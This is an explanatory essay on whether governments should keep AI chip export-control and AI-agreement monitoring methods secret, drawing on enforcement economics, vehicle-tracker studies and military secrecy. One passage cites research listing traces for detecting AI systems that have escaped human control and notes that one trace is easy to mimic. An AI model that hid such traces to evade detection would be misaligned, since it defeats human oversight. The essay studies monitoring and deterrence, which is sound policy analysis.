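# Should AI governance monitoring methods be kept secret to strengthen deterrence?

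## What is monitored, and which parts can be secret

Governments that restrict who may buy advanced AI chips, or what companies may do with them, need ways to detect violations and must decide how much to reveal about those methods. For example, an export-control agency with a new method of finding smuggled chips could announce it, hoping that smugglers will judge the trade too risky and stop, or keep it secret, hoping to catch smugglers who take no precautions. The choice also affects the companies whose shipments the agency checks, the government of the country where the smuggled chips end up, and the legislators who fund the agency. Regulators face a similar choice when they check on AI developers, and so would states if they signed agreements limiting AI and had to check on one another.

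### Chips, data centres and export controls

AI chips are processors built for the very large calculations needed to train and run AI models, and data centres house them by the thousand. They are physical objects, and very few firms can make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy software and send it across a border in minutes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. An inspector could in principle count every new AI chip as it leaves the factory.

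Large data centres are also hard to hide. Satellites can reliably identify sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller sites. Most proposals therefore cover only large-scale computing, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

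Still, many chips remain unaccounted for. The research group Epoch AI, whose counts Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites through public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

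Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain places. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. Its main worry is diversion, which means moving an exported product to a user or country that its licence does not allow. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Tavenner interviewed, compares the trade to an iceberg because investigators know only about the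 diversion they have detected. Any estimate of the total depends heavily on whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to cover remote use of chips as well as shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre in a third country now needs a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. BIS therefore has to know who is using a chip remotely, which it cannot learn by locating the chip.

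### Who monitors whom

Monitoring is collecting information about whether someone is following a rule. Verification is using that information to judge whether they are complying, with enough confidence to act on the judgement. For example, a signal showing that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur is monitoring data, and an official who renews the owner's licence because the chips have not moved is relying on verification. Deterrence occurs when people who could break a rule choose not to because they expect to be caught and face consequences. It depends on what they believe, which may differ from what the monitor can actually do. "Sources and methods" is an intelligence term for the people, devices and techniques an agency uses to get information.

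In most current monitoring, a state checks its own exporters. BIS draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, self-reports by companies that broke the rules, and checks at customers' sites abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) divides the work into establishing where the chips are, who has them and what they are for. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar concludes that the most workable methods for now have private companies do much of the checking. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has moved in that direction. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to prove where each chip is. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and BIS audits use its records (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export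 compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026).

When a regulator oversees AI developers, it monitors their models and the conduct of the companies. The leading American example is a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models, which the White House finalised in August 2026.

Monitoring of one state by another under an AI agreement is still mostly theoretical. According to Baker and colleagues, the monitoring state has to confirm both that the other state is using AI chips as it declared and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They describe six layers of checks that could do this, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes and the work of intelligence agencies. Arms control treaties set a precedent from the 1970s onwards by allowing each side to watch the other with its own satellites and other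 remote tools, known as national technical means.

The more a monitoring method depends on the monitored party's cooperation, the less secret it can be. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on special rules about hardware. A state can keep its satellites' capabilities secret, but it cannot send inspectors into another country's data centre without that country knowing, and it would struggle to put a checking device on a rival's chips without first letting the rival's engineers take the device apart.

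### Five things that can be secret

People who argue for or against secret monitoring often have different secrets in mind. A monitor can conceal that a capability exists, how it works, where and when it is used, what it has found, or the rules that govern its use. It can conceal one of these and publish the rest. There are examples of each kind of secret in AI.

US authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of AI chips and kept the existence of this capability secret. The public learned of the practice in August 2025 from a Reuters report, reprinted by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025).

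A government can make a finding public while keeping its monitoring method secret. In February 2026 a US official said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite the US ban, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

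Where and when monitoring happens can stay secret even after everything else about it is public. Smugglers have known since 2025 that a shipment may contain a tracker, but not which shipments do. The reporters who broke the story could not establish how often the authorities had used the trackers.

Findings can be kept secret even when the monitoring method is public. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, for example, is open source, so anyone can study it. Its records go into BIS audits, and if they showed that a batch of chips had moved, BIS could open an investigation without telling the owner.

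The White House has kept the governing rules of its AI testing framework secret. When the framework was finished, the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This kind of secrecy is harder to defend as a way of catching violators, because knowing who may order a test and what happens to the results does not help a company pass it. One exception is a threshold for testing, because a developer who knew it could stay just below it.

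### Four audiences

An announcement cannot reach smugglers alone. At least four groups would read it, and they would use it differently.

Violators would use knowledge of the monitoring methods to estimate their chance of being caught and look for ways to lower it. Some would drop the plan, and others would change their route, paperwork or equipment. The official who accused DeepSeek also expected the company to remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips, so at least one government assumes that the people it watches will remove evidence if they know what would expose them.

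A rival state accused of cheating, or asked to accept limits on its own AI work, could examine a disclosed monitoring method and decide whether to trust the results. It could also copy the method or learn from it what to hide. If it has no method to examine, it can simply dispute the accuser's motives. When the DeepSeek accusation came out, the Chinese embassy in Washington issued a statement, printed by Deccan Herald, objecting to the "expansive use of export controls".

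Law-abiding firms want to know what they must do, what it will cost and whether it will delay their customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin supported the effort to weed out smugglers but worried that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". His company would promise to install Nvidia's location tool if that would help those customers get approval. A firm can make such an offer only if it knows the tool exists. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a Commerce Department that is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, so law-abiding firms may be getting less guidance than they used to.

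The public, legislators, courts, journalists and watchdog groups would use the information to judge whether the monitoring works, is lawful and is worth the money. In early December 2026, Congress was considering a requirement for location trackers on some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Members would struggle to weigh such a bill without some idea of what BIS can already detect. They could learn this in classified briefings, but the voters and companies the bill would affect could not.

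### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

Those who favour secrecy argue that violators who know the monitoring methods can prepare for them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, list twelve traces by which outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped human control. They rate one, nonstop activity at a pace no human could sustain, as of low value for detection because it is easy to mimic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists possible evasion techniques for each of its ten methods. Similarly, a builder who knows that satellite detection becomes unreliable below 10 megawatts has a reason to build several small sites instead of one large one.

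Some methods work only while the target is unaware of them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) envisages officials posing as buyers or sellers of AI chips to infiltrate smuggling networks. The treaty can announce that such operations will happen, but an officer is no longer useful once their identity is known. Another argument for secrecy is that good methods are scarce and slow to replace, so an agency that reveals one to make a single announcement loses future detections.

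Those who favour openness reply that monitoring cannot deter smugglers who don't know about it. Hidden monitoring can catch people after the fact, but by then the chips may be running in a data centre beyond the agency's reach. Some methods need publicity to work at all. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed unanimously in May 2026, would create a programme at BIS to reward whistleblowers (Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The reward cannot motivate a warehouse clerk who has never heard of it. A method also keeps some value once smugglers can get round it, because doing so costs them money. Avellar counts that added cost as a benefit in its own right, and Feldgoise thinks it could deter some smuggling, though he calls the amount unknowable.

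Another argument for openness has little to do with smugglers. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust that others are doing the same, and they list as a weakness of national intelligence that its findings are harder for third parties to verify. They also warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they want guardrails against both. Outsiders cannot tell whether those guardrails are working if the system is kept secret from them.

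Much of the disagreement about deterrence is over how would-be smugglers respond when they learn of a new check. If most give up, announcing the check prevents diversions that a secret method could only have punished. If most find another route, the agency has lost the advantage of secrecy and the chips still reach China.

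## How the risk of being caught deters, and what secrecy adds

Economists usually assume that a would-be violator compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) write this comparison as *x* − *pT* > 0, where *x* is the gain, *p* is the probability that the police are watching and *T* is the penalty. People break the rule if the inequality holds for them and comply otherwise. Suppose a reseller could make $1 million by diverting a batch of AI chips and would lose $5 million if caught. The diversion pays only if the chance of being caught is below 20%.

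The people in this model know *p*, but real smugglers have to guess it. The detection probability is the true chance that the monitor discovers a given violation in time to matter. The perceived detection probability is a would-be violator's estimate of that chance, and only this estimate affects the decision. A reseller who puts the risk at 5% when it is really 60% will go ahead and probably get caught. If the reseller instead puts it at 60% when it is really 5%, they will hold back, even though the agency would almost certainly have missed the shipment.

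A capability that nobody suspects raises the actual risk of being caught but not the perceived risk, so it can catch violators without deterring them. Few capabilities are completely unsuspected, however. A cautious smuggler will assume that the authorities have some methods outsiders don't know about, and will raise their estimate of the risk accordingly. An agency can also raise the perceived risk later by publicising arrests that result from a secret method, but the deterrence then comes from the publicity, which is too late to prevent the first shipments.

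The condition also limits what any monitoring can achieve. A probability cannot exceed 1, so someone whose gain is larger than the penalty will break the rule even if discovery is certain. In that case, whether the agency publishes or hides its methods makes no difference to deterrence.

### Secret sites or a published list

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) asked when inspectors should announce what they will inspect. The paper is mainly about school exams and uses the police and speeding drivers as a metaphor. An exam can cover only part of the syllabus, just as the police can watch only part of the road. Pupils who know which topics will come up will study those and neglect the others. Pupils who don't know may study everything, or they may study nothing because no single topic seems likely enough to be worth the effort.

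An agency that inspects data centres faces the same choice. Suppose 100 sites hold AI chips under the same rule, and the agency can inspect 10 of them. Each operator would gain 1 by breaking the rule and pay a penalty of 5 if caught, and inspections detect every violation. If the agency keeps secret which sites it will inspect, each operator faces a 10% chance of inspection and so an expected penalty of 0.5. That is less than the gain, so all 100 break the rule and the agency catches 10. If it publishes the list, the 10 operators on it comply because they would be certain to pay the penalty, and the other 90 break the rule because they know they won't be inspected.

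If the agency has 30 inspections and keeps the sites secret, the expected penalty rises to 1.5, which is more than the gain, so all 100 operators comply. If it published the list, only the 30 operators on it would comply, because the other 70 would know they were safe. The advantage shifts from publishing to secrecy at 20 inspections, where the expected penalty equals the gain.

An agency with few inspections can deter more operators by publishing a shortlist of sites and the number it will inspect, but not which ones, than by publishing the exact list of sites it will inspect. With 10 inspections and a shortlist of 49 sites, each listed operator faces a 10 in 49 chance of inspection and an expected penalty of about 1.02. This is just above the gain from violating, so all 49 comply.

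| Inspections | Sites that comply if every location is secret | Sites that comply if the agency publishes the exact list | Sites that comply if it publishes the best shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 74 |
| 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 (every site is on it) |

None of this works unless operators know how many inspections the agency carries out. If it carries out 30 but operators believe it carries out 5, they put the expected penalty at 0.25 and all of them break the rule. The agency then catches 30 violators whom it could have deterred by announcing the number. So it should publish the number of inspections even where it should keep the sites secret.

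An agency that can carry out 10 inspections would deter more violations if operators believed it could carry out 30. Eeckhout and colleagues describe a school of criminologists who explain police crackdowns as such bluffs, in which a show of force leads people to overestimate the risk during the quiet periods that follow. Lawrence Sherman, writing in 1990, recommended that police publicise a crackdown heavily and then withdraw in secret, but warned that the bluff could stop working if they used it too often. Eeckhout and colleagues set this explanation aside because it requires offenders to misjudge the risk repeatedly. A smuggling network that loses far fewer shipments than the agency's announcements led it to expect will presumably lower its estimate of the risk.

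The example also shows why an agency might choose secrecy for the wrong reason. It catches 10 violators with 10 secret inspections and none with a published list or shortlist, even though more sites comply when it publishes. Calford and DeAngelo, in *Ambiguous Enforcement*, an early draft of a paper on policing, distinguish monitors who want to minimize violations from monitors who want to maximize citations. If Congress judged BIS by the number of chips it seized, BIS would have a reason to keep its inspections secret even when publishing a shortlist would prevent more diversion.

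Lazear concludes that an examiner should announce exactly what the test will cover to pupils who find learning hard, and be vaguer with more able pupils. For inspections, this means that publishing the locations works better when the monitor is weak relative to the temptation to cheat, and keeping them secret works better when it is strong. BIS has a small budget and polices a very profitable trade, so it is closer to the weak case. However, the example assumes that operators cannot move their chips from a listed site to an unlisted one. A smuggler who can do that will easily evade inspection if the shortlist is published.

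### Announced crackdowns

All the operators in the example have the same gain, but real populations are mixed. Eeckhout and his co-authors extend the argument to people who differ in how much they want to break the rule, when the police cannot tell them apart. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% risk of being checked, and all 50 tempted people offend. Suppose instead that half the people in each group have brown eyes and half have blue, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue. Only the 25 tempted people with blue eyes now offend. The police have halved crime with the same number of checks by treating otherwise identical people differently and announcing it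 in advance.

Crackdowns of this kind do not always help. If *F* is the share of people whose gain is below a given level, then the share who offend at monitoring level *p* is 1 − *F*(*pT*). If each extra unit of monitoring deters fewer people than the one before, this curve is convex and the police should watch everyone equally. Where the curve is concave, a little monitoring deters almost nobody and somewhat more deters many, so the police should concentrate their monitoring on some people. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, one watched closely and the other lightly or not at all. The division has an effect only if people know which group they are in, and Eeckhout and colleagues note that in practice the police must tell them.

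The Belgian province of Eastern Flanders ran something close to this scheme, and the paper analyses its records for 2000 to 2003, which cover 6.5 million cars. The police announced radar checks through newspapers, radio, the internet and local shops. Each announcement named a section of highway and a six-hour window, but not the direction of traffic, the exact spot or the length of the check, which averaged about three hours. The police generally hid the machine so that drivers would not brake beside it and then speed up again. They could also use a second machine without announcing it. Drivers therefore knew that the risk of being caught was higher on a given section of road during a given period, but not exactly where the radar was.

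The authors estimate that drivers on the two main highways had a 0.8% to 1.7% chance of being monitored in unannounced periods and a 20% to 24% chance in announced ones. Speeding fell by 5.0% to 15.5% on one highway and by 8.0% to 18.7% on the other, depending on which other factors the statistical model included. On a third, shorter road it fell by 1.9% to 8.6%. These reductions are fairly small given that the risk rose at least fourteenfold. Some drivers may not have heard the announcements, and others may have heard them and not cared. The authors cannot separate these explanations, because they inferred the perceived risk from the police timetable instead of asking drivers.

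The police still caught speeders when they announced their checks. On one of the main highways, a passing driver was about nineteen times as likely to get a ticket during an announced check as at other times, because monitoring rose much more than speeding fell. An agency that announces where it will concentrate its checks may therefore still bring many cases.

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan set up checkpoints for drunk drivers without officially announcing them and, as part of an experiment, varied the times and places at random. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* reports that night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. Drivers knew that the police could not afford to keep the checks up for ever, but they could not tell when or where the next checkpoint would be, and taking a back road no longer reliably avoided it.

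People in Rajasthan could learn about the campaign by coming across a checkpoint, but this takes time. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the experiment, argues that police can use the delay by concentrating on the most productive location before offenders adjust. However, the checks do not deter drivers who have not yet learned of them. Smugglers would probably learn about unannounced chip inspections more slowly than drivers learn about roadblocks, because inspections are rarer and the people caught may not know what gave them away.

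### Hidden trackers in cars

The closest parallel to a tracker in a crate of chips is LoJack, a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards that an installer hid in one of many places inside a car. It stayed silent until the owner reported a theft, and the police then switched it on remotely and followed the signal. Thieves could know that LoJack existed because it was a commercial product, but they couldn't tell from the outside whether a car had one.

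Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how LoJack's arrival affected car theft in the United States. According to the University of Notre Dame's teaching slides on the study, *Lojack*, they used data from 1981 to 1994 on 57 cities with more than 250,000 people. LoJack came first to Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Because it arrived in different places at different times, Ayres and Levitt could compare cities before and after its arrival while accounting for local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

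They found that car theft dropped sharply once LoJack was available and that other crime did not change appreciably. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), gives their estimate for central cities as one theft avoided each year for every three LoJacks installed. It also reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, against about 60% of stolen cars overall, and that the arrest rate was three times as high. In Los Angeles, the signals led police to 53 "chop shops", where thieves took stolen cars apart for sale.

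The same summary reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack was introduced. Not all of the decline can be attributed to LoJack, because crime rates were changing quickly in those years, according to the Notre Dame slides. The slides also show that the LoJack cities were larger than the average city in the study and had about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 people, compared with 12, so their rates had further to fall. The estimate of one theft per three devices is better evidence because it comes from comparing cities.

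The effect is still remarkable, given that only about 2% of cars had LoJack five years after it entered a market. The explanation is that professional thieves steal many cars. If 3% of cars have LoJack, a thief who steals one car has a 3% chance of picking a protected one. A thief who steals 50 has a 78% chance of picking at least one, because the chance of avoiding them all is 0.97^50, or about 22%. At 100 cars, the chance of picking at least one rises to 95%. In a 2007 blog post, *freakonomics of car theft*, Ian Ayres attributes the general deterrent effect to fear among professional thieves.

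Chip smugglers also make repeated shipments. If authorities hid a tracker in one shipment in 20, a smuggler who moved 20 shipments would have a 64% chance of handling at least one tracker, compared with 5% for an employee who diverted a single shipment. Hidden trackers should therefore deter organised networks more than occasional offenders, provided that the networks know trackers are in use and that one discovery leads investigators to the rest of the operation.

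In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had the device. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied an agreement under which Ford fitted LoJack for free to every new car of certain models in certain states. The programme began with the Ford Windstar in Jalisco in 2001, spread to three more states in 2002 and eventually covered nine models. Ford's distributors advertised the programme in the local media. Gonzalez-Navarro compared each model's theft rates in each state before and after the programme, using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004.

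Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from an average of 247 a year to 128. Since insurers recorded a theft even when the police recovered the car, the fall means that thieves made fewer attempts. But thefts of the same models rose by 52% in states without LoJack, or by about 22 cars a year, which is 18% of the reduction. In the nearest states, within 320 kilometres, the rise was 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift towards other models, and concluded that thieves were supplying a market in spare parts for particular cars. Buyers still wanted Windstar parts, so some thieves stole Windstars in states where they had no tracker.

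Publicity therefore worked in Mexico, in the sense that four-fifths of the thefts it prevented did not reappear elsewhere. It mainly protected the cars that thieves knew had LoJack, whereas in American cities uncertainty about which cars had it protected every owner. The two studies also differed in coverage, since every new car of the chosen models in the Mexican programme had LoJack, against perhaps one in 50 cars on American streets, and the countries had different police forces and markets for stolen cars. The contrast supports hiding which items carry a tracker, but it does not show how much of the difference came from hiding them.

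The Mexican programme included an accidental test of partial secrecy. The tracking service was free for a year and then cost about $100 annually. Only 60% of owners renewed it, and thieves could not tell from the outside which cars were still tracked. Thefts were 51% lower in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second, so most of the deterrent effect remained after 40% of cars had lost their protection. Thieves may not have known that owners could let the service lapse. Alternatively, the first few trackers may provide most of the deterrence, which would fit the American evidence. In that case, an agency could announce a tracking programme for chips, fit trackers to a fraction of shipments and keep most of the benefit.

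Hiding a LoJack weakens the incentive to pay for one. NBER estimates that the American owner and insurer receive less than 10% of the total benefit, because a hidden LoJack does not make a thief any less likely to choose that particular car. As a result, private buyers bought far too few. A chip company that paid for hidden trackers would be in much the same position, since the trackers would also make its competitors' shipments safer. If governments want randomly placed trackers, they will probably have to require them or pay for them.

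### Vague odds and stated odds

Agencies can also keep the odds of a check vague by announcing that checks take place but not how many. The 100-site example gives no reason to do so. If operators guess the odds correctly on average, vagueness adds no deterrence, and if they guess too low, the deterrent effect is lost. Vague odds help only if people dislike them, as laboratory research suggests many do. Psychologists call this preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

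Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested whether uncertainty deters cheating. Each of 44 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem made 27 choices between keeping 40 shekels, then about $8, and taking another 30 at the risk of being "caught" and fined. In some rounds the chance of being caught was a fixed figure such as 10%. In others it was equally likely to be 5% or 15%. In a third kind of round it was 5% or 15%, but participants had no information about which was more likely. The experimenters varied the fine in the same three ways. The average penalty was the same in every version, and participants who took the extra money always gained on average.

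Uncertainty about either the fine or the chance of being caught deterred more of the participants, even though someone who cares only about averages would treat a risk of being caught that is equally likely to be 5% or 15% the same as a 10% risk. The authors suggest that uncertainty could act as a "force multiplier", letting an enforcer get the same deterrence from fewer cases. They are cautious about this result because the game involved small sums and no particular crime, and people might respond differently to a serious or shameful offense.

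In a 2012 experiment, DeAngelo and Charness told participants that they were deciding whether to speed. Participants committed significantly fewer violations when they were unsure which enforcement regime applied. Calford and DeAngelo cite the experiment in *Ambiguity and Enforcement* as evidence of uncertainty aversion. Participants also responded strongly to increases in the expected cost of speeding, which a monitor can raise without secrecy. They were much more likely to speed when they got the regime they had voted for, which complicates the case for vagueness. Their feelings about how the rule came about, or about the kind of people who chose it, seem to have mattered as well as the odds of being caught.

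Companies may be less sensitive to vague odds than students are. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, analysed risk-neutral agents, who care only about average gains and losses. Such agents are indifferent to uncertainty about detection when it comes from variation in the enforcer's resources. Baker and Raskolnikov apply this to tax, where the government is reluctant to explain the details of enforcement. On their account, a risk-neutral taxpayer who knows the average audit rate will report the same income whether this year's rate is fixed or might turn out higher or lower. Their summary of the paper, published under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), names business firms as the typical risk-neutral actors. A large chip distributor that spreads its risks over thousands of sales probably behaves more like these firms than like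 an undergraduate with 40 shekels.

Baker and Raskolnikov find that uncertainty about what the law requires, by contrast, harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the rule are more likely to attract attention. An exporter that cannot tell which sales are lawful is harmed even if it has no wish to break the rule. This is a reason for BIS to be clear about what exporters must do, whether or not it keeps its detection methods secret.

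Unpredictable punishment can also reduce cooperation. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much money to contribute to a pot that benefits the group, and can then pay to fine players who gave too little. The fine is usually three times what the punisher spends. *The cost of noise* (2021) reports an experiment in which this multiplier was random. Players contributed less and earned less, although the few earlier studies had suggested that randomness made no difference. The result concerns the size of fines that players impose on one another, so it does not directly contradict the findings about hidden odds of detection. But states that must both obey a rule and punish those who break it resemble these players more than they resemble drivers facing the police.

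Offenders may also be uncertain, after a violation, whether anyone has noticed it. Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues ran an experiment that varied both when participants learned whether they had been detected and when they were punished. Telling and punishing people immediately deterred cheating just as effectively as keeping them in suspense and punishing them late. Arrangements between these two extremes deterred it less. An agency that has quietly identified a smuggler might therefore lose no deterrence by waiting to build a larger case, as long as smugglers know that it sometimes waits, though a short delay would weaken deterrence.

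### From drivers to smugglers and governments

Most of this evidence comes from drivers, car thieves and students, and it applies unevenly to chip smuggling. The LoJack findings probably apply best, because professional car thieves and organised smugglers both handle many items for profit and can lose a whole operation through one bad choice. But smuggling networks have more money and better technical advice, and they have time to search a shipment before it reaches the buyer.

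The laboratory results from students are weaker support for keeping the odds vague when the targets are criminals. Calford and DeAngelo cite experimental evidence that criminals take more risks than students or entrepreneurs, and a separate finding that young male offenders respond to enforcement much as standard expected-utility theory predicts. If smugglers are like those offenders, vague odds will deter them less than they did students. Baker, Harel and Kugler also observe that the same rules can look uncertain to a beginner and fairly predictable to an experienced offender. A network that has sent 200 shipments and lost six has its own estimate of the risk, and keeping the number of inspections secret will not change that estimate much.

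Smugglers are also less certain than speeding drivers to be punished once detected. A Belgian driver who passed the radar well above the speed limit was almost sure to get a ticket. A smuggler whom BIS detects may live in a country that will not arrest or extradite him, and the final user of the chips may be beyond the reach of American courts. In the deterrence condition, *p* must therefore be the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that a penalty follows. If the agency can punish only a tenth of the people it identifies, identifying twice as many would still leave most of them unpunished, whichever methods it keeps secret.

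Governments differ even more from the people in these studies. A state that expects a decisive military or economic advantage from secret AI development may value that gain above any penalty its rivals would impose, and then no probability of detection would deter it. The penalty is also uncertain because it depends on what other governments are willing to do at the time. States have intelligence services that study one another's capabilities, so they may estimate a hidden monitor's strength better than a driver could estimate that of the local police, or worse if the monitor is deceiving them.

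An AI agreement also needs a different measure of success. Belgian police could count a 10% fall in speeding as an achievement because each driver who slows down makes the road somewhat safer. But if a handful of states agreed to limit AI, a single violator could defeat the agreement's purpose. Random inspections that deter most states would then be a poor substitute for monitoring that is likely to catch the one most determined to cheat.

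## What violators do once a method is known

The 100-data-centre example assumed that an inspection catches every violation, even when the operator knows inspectors are coming. Real violators can prepare for a check they know about, and staged inspections feature in the smuggling case involving the American server maker Super Micro. Announcing a method can therefore make detection seem more likely while making it less likely in practice.

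Monitors usually see signs of a violation and rarely the violation itself, so a violator who learns which sign they look for can change it and carry on as before. For example, if an agency finds diverted chips through users' warranty claims, a smuggler who discovers this can tell customers not to file them. The same buyers still get the chips and lose only the warranty. A satellite search for cooling equipment is harder to defeat, because chips give off heat wherever they run. Disguising a large data centre would cost money and probably slow the work.

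### Military secrets and countermeasures

Armed forces face a similar choice about secret weapons and sensors. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can gain politically by revealing a secret capability, but may lose the advantage it would have had in a war. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary can develop countermeasures. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that earlier scholars saw less reason to reveal capabilities because they concentrated on crises and wars, when an enemy could quickly exploit the information. In a long rivalry, a state also wants to impress its allies and its own public.

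*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes one capability that the United States kept secret and one that it revealed. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including nuclear ones. American officials kept it secret because they had nothing to replace it with and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique. To stop the interception, the Soviets would have needed expensive new procedures and encryption, and their Air Defence Forces were likely to resist such a major overhaul.

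The fear of countermeasures was sometimes justified. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders kept this secret in case the Soviets made the submarines quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who did respond, and the United States took years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

An agency that polices chip exports can ask the same two questions about each method: whether it has another way to get the information, and how easily smugglers could adapt. Smugglers will often be able to adapt more easily than the air-defence bureaucracy could in 1983, because a small network has less administration to slow it down and can change its paperwork in an afternoon.

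Governments have also looked for ways to reveal a capability without exposing how it works. A state can claim to have a capability without proving it, but Green and Long expect the adversary to disbelieve the claim. They think deception can work better, at least for a time. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding them false information about how stealth worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth.

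Deception of this kind is a poor model for a regulator. False information about how BIS finds chips would also mislead exporters and Congress, and it would give smugglers less reason to believe the agency's next announcement. Holmes proposes a simpler approach of revealing what a system can do and withholding the technical details. He also warns that people who never get to practise with a very secret system may use it badly when they need it.

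### The choice in numbers

An invented example shows when a monitor should reveal a method. In it, 100 potential violators have the same gain of 1 and penalty of 5 as the data-centre operators, so they comply only if they expect more than a 20% chance of being caught. The agency's only monitoring method catches 40% of violations, but nobody suspects it exists. All 100 therefore break the rule, and the agency catches 40.

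Suppose the agency reveals the method, and violators adapt so well that the method would catch only 10% of them. The expected penalty is 0.5, so all 100 still break the rule, and the agency catches 10 instead of 40. If the method would still catch 25% after they adapted, the expected penalty would be 1.25 and all 100 would comply.

| What the agency does | Detection probability | Violations | Caught | Undetected |
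|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the method secret | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Reveals it, and violators adapt well | 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Reveals it, and violators adapt poorly | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals only the 40% catch rate, and violators believe it | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agency should reveal the method if the probability of detection after disclosure is higher than the gain from a violation divided by the penalty. How well the method works in secret doesn't affect whether it deters violators who know how to beat it. Holmes's proposal, in the last row of the table, is the best outcome for the agency because it deters everyone and keeps the method intact. But violators have to believe the figure, and the agency has to support it with arrests that do not reveal the method.

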